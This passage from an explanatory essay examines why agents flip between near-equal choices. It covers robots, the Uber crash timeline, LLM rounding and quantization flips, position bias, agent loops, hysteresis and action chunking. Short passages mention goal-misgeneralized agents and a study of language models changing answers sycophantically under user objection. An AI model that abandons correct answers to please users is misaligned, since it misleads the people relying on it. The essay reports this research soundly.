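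It is also unclear how much of the gain came from fewer reversals. Zhang and colleagues did not count them, and a tour can save distance even for a robot that never turns back. The first and third rows show that a robot that always went to the frontier with the highest score did slightly worse than one that ignored the scores and went to the nearest frontier.

The rule for similar scores has its own threshold, where the robot's behavior can switch. In one example, the robot started with similar scores on both sides and went to the nearest frontier. At step 42 it saw washing machines, inferred that a toilet might be close by, and began following the scores. By step 50 it had found no toilet and the scores had evened out, so it went back to choosing the nearest frontier. Both switches followed new information, but a ratio that hovered around the 10 percent threshold could also switch the rule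 repeatedly, and nothing in the method prevents that.

### The changing labels in the Uber crash

A system can also keep changing how it classifies an object while its own movement remains steady. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the car's software had classified her in the seconds before the impact.

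| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
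| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or moving along the next lane. The car covered nearly 90 metres between first detecting her and recognising that a collision was imminent.

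By then the car could not avoid her within the software's braking limits. The software suppressed emergency braking for one second to guard against false alarms, then began a plan to slow down gradually. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

The labels may have changed because their scores were nearly equal, which would be expected to produce rapid alternation between "vehicle" and "other". This is an inference, because the NTSB's timeline lists only the label at each moment, not the scores behind it. The software combined lidar, radar and cameras, and gave priority to some sensors and to recent detections. A change in priority, or a large change in how the pedestrian appeared to the lidar, could have produced the same sequence without a near-tie.

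Whatever made the labels change, much of the problem was that the software discarded her earlier positions. If it had kept them, it could have detected that the object was moving across the road, even while its classification was uncertain. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

Uber also simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her. It also classified her correctly, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the history helped on its own. The older version never classified her as a pedestrian and wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

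The NTSB's contributing factors include Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing.

### Agents whose goals have come apart

Experiments on goal misgeneralization seem a natural place to look for dithering, because they separate two things that always went together in training, so an agent that had learned to value both would have two targets.

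The coin agent of Langosco and colleagues mostly committed to reaching the end of the level. This is weak evidence about ties, though, because the agent seems to have valued the end of the level far more than the coin almost everywhere, so it would have had no reason to hesitate between them.

The maze experiments of Brown and Young come closer to testing a tie, since they offer an agent two objects, but their results would not show whether an agent was shuttling between the objects or lost. Its path would show this. A more direct test would be to vary the starting position until the agent chose each object about half the time, then count how often it reversed direction on the way.

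In such a test, the agent should commit to one object soon after it leaves the tie, unless the objects look less valuable up close, as the boxes did to the warehouse robot. Separating the goals could make the objects look less valuable up close. For example, a coin in the middle of a level might look less familiar as the agent approaches and sees more of the coin's surroundings.

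## Do language models flip between near-equal outputs?

A language model writes by choosing from a list, much as a greedy robot does, but its list is far longer. At each step it scores every *token* (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, adds one to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text as input. A 1,000-token answer therefore has 1,000 steps at which a tie could occur.

Language models usually draw the next token at random from a softmax distribution over the token scores. At a temperature of zero they take the token with the highest score, which is called *greedy decoding*. A frozen model given the same prompt twice should then write the same text, but in practice the two outputs often differ.

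### Why rounding can reverse two tokens

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when it is added to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A language model computes each token's score with many additions, so if two tokens are nearly tied, a different order can change which one is ahead.

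*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order of the additions changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to split up the additions depends on the size of the batch. The same batch always gives the same result, but the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Users can't see or control this, so the output looks random to them.

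The number format also affects how often outputs tie. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, points out that BF16 scores are spaced 0.0625 to 0.25 apart. Exact ties are rare in networks with finer outputs, but in the 19 models tested, the top two tokens tied at a median of 1.16 percent of greedy decoding steps. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would contain about 12 exact ties.

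### Following one flip

Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 texts continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so the flip introduced no error, but it changed the input the model used to score every later token.

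This first split explains little of the final variety. The 8 runs that wrote "New York City" can account for at most 8 of the 80 texts, so the other 992 runs must have split into at least 72 versions at later near-ties.

Thinking Machines then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, while the standard software took 26. The near-ties remain after the fix, but every run resolves them the same way.

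### Reasoning models and number formats

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much such flips affect test scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. They did this in three number formats: BF16, FP16 (also 16-bit, but with finer steps) and the much more precise 32-bit FP32. Two of the models were *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

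The table shows the standard deviations of the results across the 12 set-ups on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Those for accuracy are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Answer length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
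| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 119 tokens |

The test has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the accuracy by 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the first model's accuracy varied by only about one point in BF16, although more than 90 percent of its answers diverged somewhere, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. The length comparison also exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of model, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.

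In one example from the paper, a small numerical difference was enough to make two BF16 runs diverge. At the point of divergence, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while the second gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The two words' scores differed by 0.125 in the first run, which is exactly one BF16 step for scores between 16 and 32, and were essentially equal in the second. Moving one score by a single step would account for the whole change.

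Yuan and colleagues found that the top two tokens in reasoning models are often very close in probability. These models also write longer texts, so each answer contains more near-ties.

### Are all these flips near-ties?

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on the same chip. TinyLlama, a small model, wrote different answers with the two formats to 59 of 100 school mathematics problems. In 30 of these, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16 where the answers diverged. In the other 29, the gap was at least 0.001, and Du and colleagues attribute these flips to rounding errors that had built up earlier in the computation.

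The gap between the top two scores distinguished the answers that diverged from those that agreed, and was typically several units in the answers that agreed. The size of the rounding error inside the network did not distinguish the two groups.

Du and colleagues tried to break near-ties by rounding the scores to the nearest 0.001 and taking the lowest-numbered token if two came out equal. Agreement between the formats stayed at 41 percent, because the two formats' scores typically differed by about 0.026, far too much for this rounding to remove. Coarser rounding would create new boundaries between the rounded values, much like the special rules for hard cases that Lamport rejected.

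Many of the flips changed the text but not the result. TinyLlama reached the same final number on 58 percent of the problems, although only 41 percent of the texts were identical. When a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote programs, the two formats produced the same test outcome on 97.6 percent of tasks and the same text on only 26.2 percent.

On the mathematics problems, however, the same model's answers changed between right and wrong on 19 out of 100. Nine were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so the changes nearly cancelled out and accuracy was 27 percent in BF16 and 28 percent in FP16. A model that solved 66 percent of the problems had only 2 such changes, so this may mainly affect models that are close to guessing.

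### Flips under compression

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, usually by *quantization*, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. Quantization changes the scores much more than reordering additions does. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six quantization methods on seven sets of questions. Accuracy stayed within about 2 percent of the original, but up to 13.6 percent of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

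The gains and losses nearly cancel, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right, because wrong answers are easier to change. They tend to have a smaller *top margin*, the difference in probability between the model's best and second-best answers. On a broad knowledge test, the average top margin for Llama2-70b, a large model of the time, was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A 4-bit version changed 13.2 percent of the wrong answers and 5.0 percent of the right ones.

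Suppose such a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. Compression makes about 3 right answers wrong and changes about 5 of the 40 wrong answers. With four options per question, perhaps 2 of those 5 become right. Accuracy falls by one percentage point, although five answers switched between right and wrong.

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) examines the link between margins and flips in *reward models*, which score other models' answers so that a program can pick the best one. Quantization to 4 bits changed 1.1 to 12.3 percent of the reward models' choices between two answers. In one case it changed 119 of 2,985 choices, of which 60 became wrong and 59 became right, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

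In every setting, at least 89 percent of the flips occurred where the original margin was less than twice the standard deviation of the disturbance. The Gaussian formula used earlier for the corridor gave flip rates that were roughly right but always somewhat too high. It failed for language models that judge answers by naming the better one. For one judge, it predicted flips in 23.6 percent of choices, but 37.6 percent flipped. Some judges flipped even where the margin was three to five times the typical disturbance, so near-ties alone cannot explain their behaviour.

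Larger reward models flipped less often because fewer of their choices were close to a tie. In one family, the share of choices within two standard deviations of a tie fell from 25 percent in the smallest model to 7 percent in the largest, and the flip rate fell from 6.8 to 1.2 percent.

Compressing a reward model changed which of 64 candidate solutions it picked as best on 14.6 to 65.7 percent of mathematics problems, but changed the final answer on only 2.6 to 9.6 percent. Many of the solutions reach the same final answer, so switching between them makes no difference to the result. Flips did more harm when the candidates included persuasive wrong solutions. With one quantization method, 146 choices went from right to wrong and 54 from wrong to right, although another method had the opposite effect on a second family of models.

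Almeida Felicio measured single-token flips in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of the 19 models. Each copy scored the same text as the original, so one flip could not cause others. The share of tokens that flipped was close to the average change in token probabilities, calculated with the formula Schaul and colleagues used for policy churn, and the median ratio between the two was 1.05. Among close choices, the disturbances narrowed the gap about as often as they widened it, so compression seems to shift the gap in no consistent direction, and the number of close choices seems to determine how many flip.

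Some of the flips that researchers attribute to compression may come from the server. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a study in which Blagojevich and Sunderland first count the flips caused by restarts and changes of batch, then report only the flips beyond that number.

### When the order of the options decides

Listing the same options in a different order can also change a model's choice. Suppose option X scores g higher than option Y on content alone, and being listed first adds b to either option's score. X then leads by g + b when listed first and by g − b when listed second. The model picks X in both orders if g is larger than b, but picks whichever option is listed first if g is smaller.

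Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested this by having seven open models choose between two investments that differed in expected return and risk. The models saw each pair in both orders, and there were 1,260 pairs of each type.

| Type of choice | Decided by position | Average strength of preference |
|---|---|---|
| One option clearly better | 0% | 6.1 |
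| Higher return against lower risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| Equally good by the model's own estimated preferences | 42% | 1.8 |

The last column is the difference between the two scores after removing the effect of position. It is above zero even for the "equal" pairs, so those were near-ties rather than exact ties.

When four of the models explained their reasoning before choosing, the estimated position bias grew in all four and changed direction in one. The weight they gave to return and risk also grew, but by less.

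Other recent studies also found that the order of options affects models' choices. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), shopping agents chose the first product in 56.3 percent of 14,976 trials, and in about 65 percent when they had little other basis for choosing. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) asked 30 models to choose between short-term and long-term options, and for several model families the order mattered most at horizons of one to five years. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that telling a shopping agent to ignore position did not remove the effect.

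The size and direction of the bias depend on the model. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three models that judged pairs of summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no preference for either position. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second. In the 908 cases where its verdict depended on the order, it picked whichever summary came second in 794 and whichever came first in one.

Agents can also favor the first option when there is no near-tie. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time. Some never waited for a second proposal to compare it with.

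*Utility Engineering* (2025) interprets order effects as expressions of indifference. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o always answered "A", whichever option that was. Counting such cases as 50–50 preferences made the model's other choices easier to predict, which supports the interpretation. But Buchanan and Foster's results suggest that option order can also determine the answer when the model has a mild preference.

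Position bias, unlike rounding noise, is the same on every run. It only moves the tie boundary, as a constant error in a robot's sensor would. Swapping the options will reveal it, but repeating the question in the same order will not.

### The text so far as memory

Unlike the agent in the corridor, a language model cannot return to an earlier input within one answer, because each token it writes is added to its input. The rule that turns inputs into scores is fixed, but the input contains a record of the model's earlier choices.

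The text a language model has already written probably moves it away from most ties. After the model has written "Queens", words that fit with Queens become more likely. An agent that has written "I will fix this by rewriting the parser" is likely to go on with the parser, even if another plan looked just as good a moment before. A near-tie then leads to different results in different runs, but each run keeps to its own choice. A poor first choice can persist for the same reason.

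But a growing record doesn't rule out loops. Almeida Felicio notes that base models, which haven't been further trained to follow instructions, tend to loop under greedy decoding. Their inputs are never identical but are similar enough to produce the same words again. An agent can also lose part of its record if the software around it deletes or shortens old text. Its situation may then look the same as before, as the fork in the trail did to the robot that kept returning to the blocked path.

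### Agents that go back and forth

Language-model agents, which act by calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor, sometimes undo and redo their own work. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) gives the clearest figures, for systems that improve a program through many rounds of edits. Across 121 runs, the median share of added lines that were identical to lines the system had deleted earlier was about 30 percent. The deletion was typically about five rounds before. The share rose over time in 118 of the runs.

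This could be alternation between two nearly equal designs, but a line of code can also return because many versions of a program need it. The study counted lines rather than differences in score, so it doesn't show whether the designs were nearly equal.

Much of what people call looping is repetition of one action. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash repeated an identical tool call in 30 to 45 percent of tasks when it planned one step at a time, often after the call had failed or returned nothing. When it planned the whole sequence first, it did this in 1.9 percent of tasks in one set and 5.9 percent in another. A near-tie is an unlikely cause, because an agent that rates two actions almost equally should sometimes try the other one, and here the same action seems to remain the top choice even after it has failed.

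Missing memory doesn't fully explain such repetition either. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) found web agents that repeated a failed action without mentioning in their reasoning that they had already tried it. In other cases, the ordinary code around the model causes the repetition. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) traced 69 percent of the endless loops it identified to code that set no limit on retries, tool calls or conversation turns. One planner requested new plans from the model until it got one that the program could read, regardless of how clear the model's preferences were.

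User pressure is another separate cause of changed answers, since a user's objection changes the model's input in a way that may well matter. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of such reversals, also checked how stable the answers were before any objection. For 82.7 percent of question-model pairs, the answer was the same in all 33 draws, even though some draws reversed the order of the options. If one of these stable answers changes after an objection, random variation at a near-tie is an unlikely explanation.

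Noise may even help an agent that is stuck. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) studied an agent that had to open a mechanical puzzle box, and found fewer repeated sequences of actions when its perception was noisier. The agent also succeeded less often in trials with more repetition. These results are only correlations, but they resemble the corridor example, where the softmax agent escaped a loop that trapped the greedy one.

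To test whether an agent alternates between plans because of a near-tie, researchers could restart it many times from the moment just before it changes plan. If it picks each plan about half the time, the two are nearly tied. If it abandons the current plan every time, something in its input is driving the change. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) offers a way to find such moments in coding agents by counting pieces of code that an agent deletes and later restores.

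## What stops the flipping, and what does it cost?

*Hysteresis* can stop an agent from alternating between two nearly equal plans. The agent keeps its current choice until an alternative looks better by a set margin. Many thermostats work this way. One set to 20 degrees might turn the heating on at 19.5 and off at 20.5, so a fluctuation of a tenth of a degree around 20 doesn't switch it. Learning rules that widen the action gap cannot replace this margin, because they leave exact ties unchanged.

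### How wide the margin has to be

Suppose an agent scores two targets, and no score is wrong by more than e. The difference between the scores can then be wrong by up to 2e. If the agent switches only when the other target's score is higher by a margin of more than 2e, noise cannot make it switch to a target that is equally good or worse. Noise can still make it switch to a better target earlier than it otherwise would, but cannot then make it switch back.

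In the corridor with γ = 0.99 and errors of up to 0.01, any margin above 0.02 is wide enough. Say the margin is 0.025 and the agent has left cell 5 for the left-hand reward. In cell 4, the faulty estimates from the earlier example put the right-hand reward ahead by 0.0007. That lead made the greedy agent loop endlessly, but this agent keeps going left because the lead is far below the margin. The left-hand reward's true lead grows with every step, so errors of this size cannot make the agent turn back later either.

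The drawback is that the agent also ignores real differences in value. If the left-hand reward shrinks from 1 to 0.96 while the agent is in cell 4, the right-hand reward becomes the better target by 0.0195, but the agent still goes left. Even with accurate estimates, the agent would turn round only if the left-hand reward fell below about 0.954. With estimation errors, it may keep a target that is worse by up to 0.045. This loss is still small compared with the 0.97 that the looping agent gave up.

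### Targets rather than single steps

The same margin would do great harm if the agent applied it to single steps. A wrong step in this corridor loses at most 0.0199 in value. Suppose the right-hand reward is gone and the agent is walking right. Turning round is better in every cell, but always by less than the 0.025 margin, so the agent keeps walking to the far end. A smaller margin doesn't solve this, because any margin wide enough to cancel errors of 0.01 is wider than every action gap in the corridor. Deciding more often makes the problem worse, because the gaps shrink as the time step gets shorter.

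Values differ more between targets than between steps. In cell 1, the value of the left-hand reward is 0.077 higher than that of the right-hand one, and a reward that disappears loses all its value at once.

Even between targets, hysteresis deals only with noise. At an attracting tie, the other target's lead grows as the agent approaches the one it chose, and the agent turns back once that lead exceeds the margin. Suppose a reward, like the boxes in the dim warehouse, seems to shrink by 2 percent of its true size with each step the agent takes towards it, and to grow by 2 percent with each step away. An agent with a margin of 0.025 then shuttles between cells 3 and 7, a longer loop than the one between cells 4 and 5. It would need a margin of almost 0.08 to reach a reward.

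### A decision remains at the threshold

Buridan's principle still applies to an agent with hysteresis. The agent has to choose between keeping its target and switching, and the alternative's lead can exactly equal the margin required for switching. In that case, an analogue machine could still take arbitrarily long to decide.

Either answer is acceptable at the threshold, as it was at the original tie, but the margin makes the choice more stable. A greedy agent at a tie can reverse its choice at the next reading. An agent that has just switched with a margin of 0.025 switches back only if the difference between the two scores moves by 0.05 in the other direction. Errors of up to 0.01 in each score can move that difference by at most 0.04, so they can't reverse the choice on their own. The trained controllers that De Priester and colleagues built for the circle and the obstacle apply the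 same idea to positions.

The rule doesn't determine the first choice, because the agent has no current target yet. The agent has to make that choice another way, such as by a random draw or by the order of the program's list.

### Holding a target for a minimum time

Another way to limit switching is to reconsider less often. *AnyGoal* (James, Fernando and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a switching margin in a system that sends one or more robots through simulated homes to find an object. The system scores each frontier, or edge of the explored area, by blending a vision-language model's rating with a map of where the object is likely to be. Each robot reviews its choice of frontier only every 25 steps, and it switches only if another frontier scores at least 1.5 times as high.

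James and colleagues added the factor of 1.5 because robots in early prototypes kept switching frontiers when the ratings of near-tied candidates fluctuated. The waiting time alone would not have prevented this, since a robot could still reverse at every review. It can travel up to about six metres between reviews, though, which may be far enough to break the tie.

Because the rule uses a factor rather than a fixed margin, the lead a rival needs grows with the current frontier's score. If the current frontier scores 0.3, a rival must score 0.45, a lead of 0.15. If it scores 0.6, the rival must score 0.9, a lead of 0.3. Scores in AnyGoal cannot exceed 1, so no rival can displace a frontier whose score stays above two thirds. The waiting time also means that new information may have no effect on the robot's choice of frontier for 25 of the 500 steps it has to find each object.

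One robot found the object in 41.9 percent of searches, compared with 32.1 percent for the best earlier system under the same physical restrictions. Two robots found it in 52.4 percent. The main comparisons varied the number of robots and the object-recognition software but not the hysteresis, so they don't show how much the hysteresis contributed. With two robots, 80 percent of the remaining failures came from a robot stopping in the wrong place and 20 percent from running out of steps. Endless switching between frontiers would have used up the steps, so it can explain at most that 20 percent.

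### Learning when to keep the last action

Someone has to choose the margin in a hysteresis rule. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*, trained a network to decide how strongly an agent should hold to its last action. Their *policy inertia controller* adds this network to an ordinary policy, and together they choose action a with probability

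P(a) = μ · [1 if a was the previous action, otherwise 0] + (1 − μ) · P_core(a).

P_core is the ordinary policy's probability, and μ is the inertia, a number between 0 and 1 that the controller sets at every step from the state and the previous action.

A constant μ reduces flipping but delays necessary turns. A policy that goes left or right with equal probability changes direction on half its steps. With μ = 0.8, it does so on a tenth of them, and its average walk from cell 5 to a reward falls from 25 steps to 7.2. But if the ordinary policy starts to assign all its probability to turning, the agent still has only a 20 percent chance of turning at each step, so it turns four steps late on average. The controller is meant to avoid this delay by lowering μ when a change is needed.

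Chen and colleagues prove that for any ordinary policy, some setting of μ earns at least as much reward and changes action no more often. This guarantee is weak, because setting μ = 0 everywhere meets it by leaving the policy unchanged. In their proof, they raise μ above zero only where doing so improves both measures.

They tested the method on four simulated driving tasks (changing lanes, merging, crossing an intersection and overtaking on a two-way road) and four Atari games. They measured the *oscillation ratio*, the share of steps on which the action differs from the one before. Over five training runs per task, the controller had a lower oscillation ratio than DQN and SAC, a method that rewards its policy for staying random, and earned similar rewards. The reduction was largest relative to SAC, and larger in heavy traffic than in light traffic.

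In one example from the two-way road, the controller was selective. When the ordinary policy chose an unnecessary move to the right, the controller kept the car going forward. Twelve steps later the ordinary policy chose to move left, a necessary change, and the controller allowed it.

The comparison with SAC probably makes the controller look better than it is. On the driving tasks, Chen and colleagues trained the combined policy at a temperature of 0.01 and ordinary SAC at 0.1. A lower temperature makes a policy less random even without inertia, and in their own tests, lowering the combined policy's temperature reduced its oscillation. DQN doesn't choose its actions from a distribution controlled by temperature, so the comparison with DQN is stronger evidence.

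Simpler remedies did less well. Agents that could choose to repeat an action for one, two, four or eight steps oscillated less but earned less reward after the same amount of training. A penalty of 0.05 for every change of action reduced oscillation on the two-way road but backfired at the intersection, where the only reward came from getting across. Chen and colleagues suspect that the penalty made the agents settle for a poor policy. Another possible reason is that DQN and SAC chose actions based only on the current state, so they had no direct record of which action would incur the penalty. Forcing the controller to keep μ above a high minimum reduced both oscillation and reward.

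### Two ways round an obstacle

Many robots learn by imitation instead of from rewards. People steer a robot through a task, and a network learns to predict their actions from the robot's observations. When people solve the same task in two ways, this creates a different kind of tie.

*WarmPrior* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that moves from left to right past two obstacles. The policy observes the agent's horizontal position and chooses its height. Three demonstrations pass above the obstacles and three pass below. A network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average, which is the height of the obstacles, so the agent drives into them. If half the demonstrations are at height 1 and half at height −1, predicting 0 hits the obstacles but has an average squared error of 1, while predicting 1 or −1 avoids them but has an average of 2.

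Kang and colleagues then trained a policy with *flow matching*, which gradually transforms random numbers into an action. The policy learned both the high route and the low one, but it drew new random numbers at every step and so jumped between them, a failure the researchers call *mode switching*. It had learned the right probabilities for each position, but nothing in its training linked one choice to the next.

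The common remedy is *action chunking*, in which the network predicts a sequence of actions and the robot executes several before the network predicts again. Suppose that passing an obstacle takes 24 steps and that each draw is equally likely to go above or below. A robot that draws at every step has about a one in eight million chance of staying on one side throughout. If it draws eight actions at a time, it draws only three times, and the chance rises to one in four.

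The remaining risk is at the boundaries between chunks. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes how two chunks can both be valid continuations of the same movement, yet switching from one to the other makes the robot jerk. Longer chunks mean fewer boundaries, but the robot then acts for longer on an old observation.

### Making consecutive chunks agree

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) introduces *real-time chunking*, which makes each new chunk of actions continue the previous one. The robot keeps moving while its network computes a new chunk, so if the computation takes four steps, the time for the chunk's first four actions has already passed when it is ready. The method fixes these four to the actions the robot will have executed in the meantime, then generates the rest to fit them, much as image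 software fills in a missing part of a picture. It also keeps the next few actions close to the old chunk, but less strictly, so that the robot can still respond to new observations.

WarmPrior instead changes the noise that flow matching starts from. This noise is normally centred on zero, but WarmPrior centres it on the actions the robot has just executed, or on the policy's own earlier forecast of the next chunk. The new chunk then tends to stay on the same side of the obstacle. A parameter σ sets how much noise remains. In the two-obstacle example, a small σ kept the agent to one route, and a larger σ let it use more of the possible routes.

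Kang and colleagues compared the two methods on a real robot arm, with 60 trials of each task per method.

| Method | Throwing a block | Folding a towel |
|---|---|---|
| Independent chunks | 32% | 50% |
| Real-time chunking | 57% | 67% |
| WarmPrior | 48% | 68% |
| Both | 62% | 82% |

They conclude that the methods work in different ways, because the combination beat each one alone. This is plausible for the towel, but the 5-point difference between the best two results for the block could easily be chance with 60 trials. WarmPrior also shortens the path from random numbers to action, which makes the network's task easier, so not all of its gain comes from commitment.

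Too much commitment lowered the success rate. In a simulated assembly task, the forecast version of WarmPrior succeeded 78 percent of the time at the best noise level σ, but only about 31 percent of the time with no noise. Without noise, the policy can no longer represent several routes or correct a bad forecast.

*SEAM* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that needs less computation. The robot policy predicts a chunk of 50 actions and executes 10, so 40 predictions are left over when the next chunk begins. SEAM gently pulls the first 20 actions of the new chunk towards these leftover predictions. The table shows results from 1,300 simulated runs per method. Jerk here measures how abruptly the actions change at the boundary between chunks.

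| Method | Success | Jerk at boundaries | Relative computing time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chunks | 94.8% | 0.195 | 1.00 |
| Averaging overlapping chunks | 82.7% | 0.031 | 1.00 |
| Real-time chunking | 95.1% | 0.090 | 1.22 |
| SEAM | 95.7% | 0.141 | 1.01 |

Averaging produced the smoothest motion and the most failures. The average of two incompatible movements may match neither, as with the obstacle, and Zhan and colleagues also found that averaging blurred the timing of a grasp. SEAM reduced jerk by 28 percent, but its success rate in simulation was only 0.9 points higher than that of independent chunks, a difference that could be due to chance. Smoother boundaries between chunks may still protect a real robot's motors.

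When Zhan and colleagues doubled the strength of SEAM's pull, the success rate fell to 89.5 percent. In one task, they also saw real-time chunking continue a failed grasp, because the new chunk had to follow on from the old movement.

### Is commitment the reason chunking works?

Action chunking greatly improves imitation learning, and one popular explanation is that it keeps a robot from switching between plans. If so, a robot that combines actions from different predictions should do badly. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tests this.

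They trained policies to predict chunks of 20 actions. A policy with a *fixed delay* makes a new prediction at every step from an observation several steps old, and the robot executes only one action from each prediction. With a *random delay*, the age of the observation also changes at every step, so consecutive actions can come from quite different predictions. Neither policy commits the robot to a sequence of actions. The table shows success rates on some of their simulated tasks.

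| Tasks | Latest observation, one action | Chunking | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

Random delays performed nearly as well as chunking or better throughout. On a real robot arm, they did at least as well as chunking on all three tasks, with 50 runs per task. So chunking's benefit on these tasks did not require consistency from one action to the next.

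Lazzati and colleagues offer three other explanations. First, people don't respond instantly or only to what is in front of them, so an older observation can predict their actions better than the latest one. For example, they paused at the handle before pulling a drawer open. A policy that sees only the current image cannot tell how long the pause has lasted, so it mixes "wait" and "pull" at random, while a delayed policy can reproduce the pause. Second, older observations come from before the robot's latest mistakes, when the scene looked more like the training data. Third, a policy that has learned to predict the same action from many different observations gets some of the benefit of combining the predictions of several networks.

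These experiments don't settle the matter, for two reasons. First, the policies Lazzati and colleagues trained showed little sign of choosing between distinct movements, so commitment had little to prevent. It could matter more for a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side. Second, the experiments ran at 15 to 20 decisions per second. At 50 to 60 per second, delayed policies no longer matched chunking, but they improved markedly when the robot executed actions in groups of five. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that consistency matters at high frequencies, perhaps because people adjust their movements only a few times a second.

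Commitment is therefore still a plausible explanation of why chunking helps in tasks with clearly separate routes and in fast control, but not of why it works in general. When Kang and colleagues reduced the chunk length from eight to one, the success rate on one two-armed task fell from 23.3 to 1.3 percent. Mode switching could have caused the drop, but so could any of the three effects that Lazzati and colleagues identify. WarmPrior recovered much of the lost performance in these tests, and it too could have helped by supplying information about the recent past.

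### When the world changes during a movement

Commitment should hurt performance most when something changes while the robot is acting. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) measured this for ten robot policies, which executed 1 to 20 actions between observations. A simulated arm carried out up to five instructions in a row, and a single change affected one of them. Each case ran three times: without the change, with the change in place when the instruction began, and with the change made while the arm was moving.

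A change during the movement lowered the success rate on the affected instruction by 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points, depending on the policy. Comparing this with the run where the change came earlier shows whether the timing mattered.

| Type of change | Effect of arriving mid-movement |
|---|---|
| What the robot sees, such as lighting or sensor noise | 5.4 points less harmful |
| Objects or the robot itself | no detectable effect |
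| The instruction | 9.4 points more harmful |

The last figure comes from a small exploratory test, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.6 to 16.4 points.

When only the view changes, the old plan is still right, so being partway through it helps. Resetting the arm and the policy's memory to their state at the start of the instruction removed this benefit in all ten policies. In one policy, which executes 20 actions at a time, discarding the queued actions alone removed most of the benefit. Committing to the queue helped that policy because the new images were worse than the old ones.

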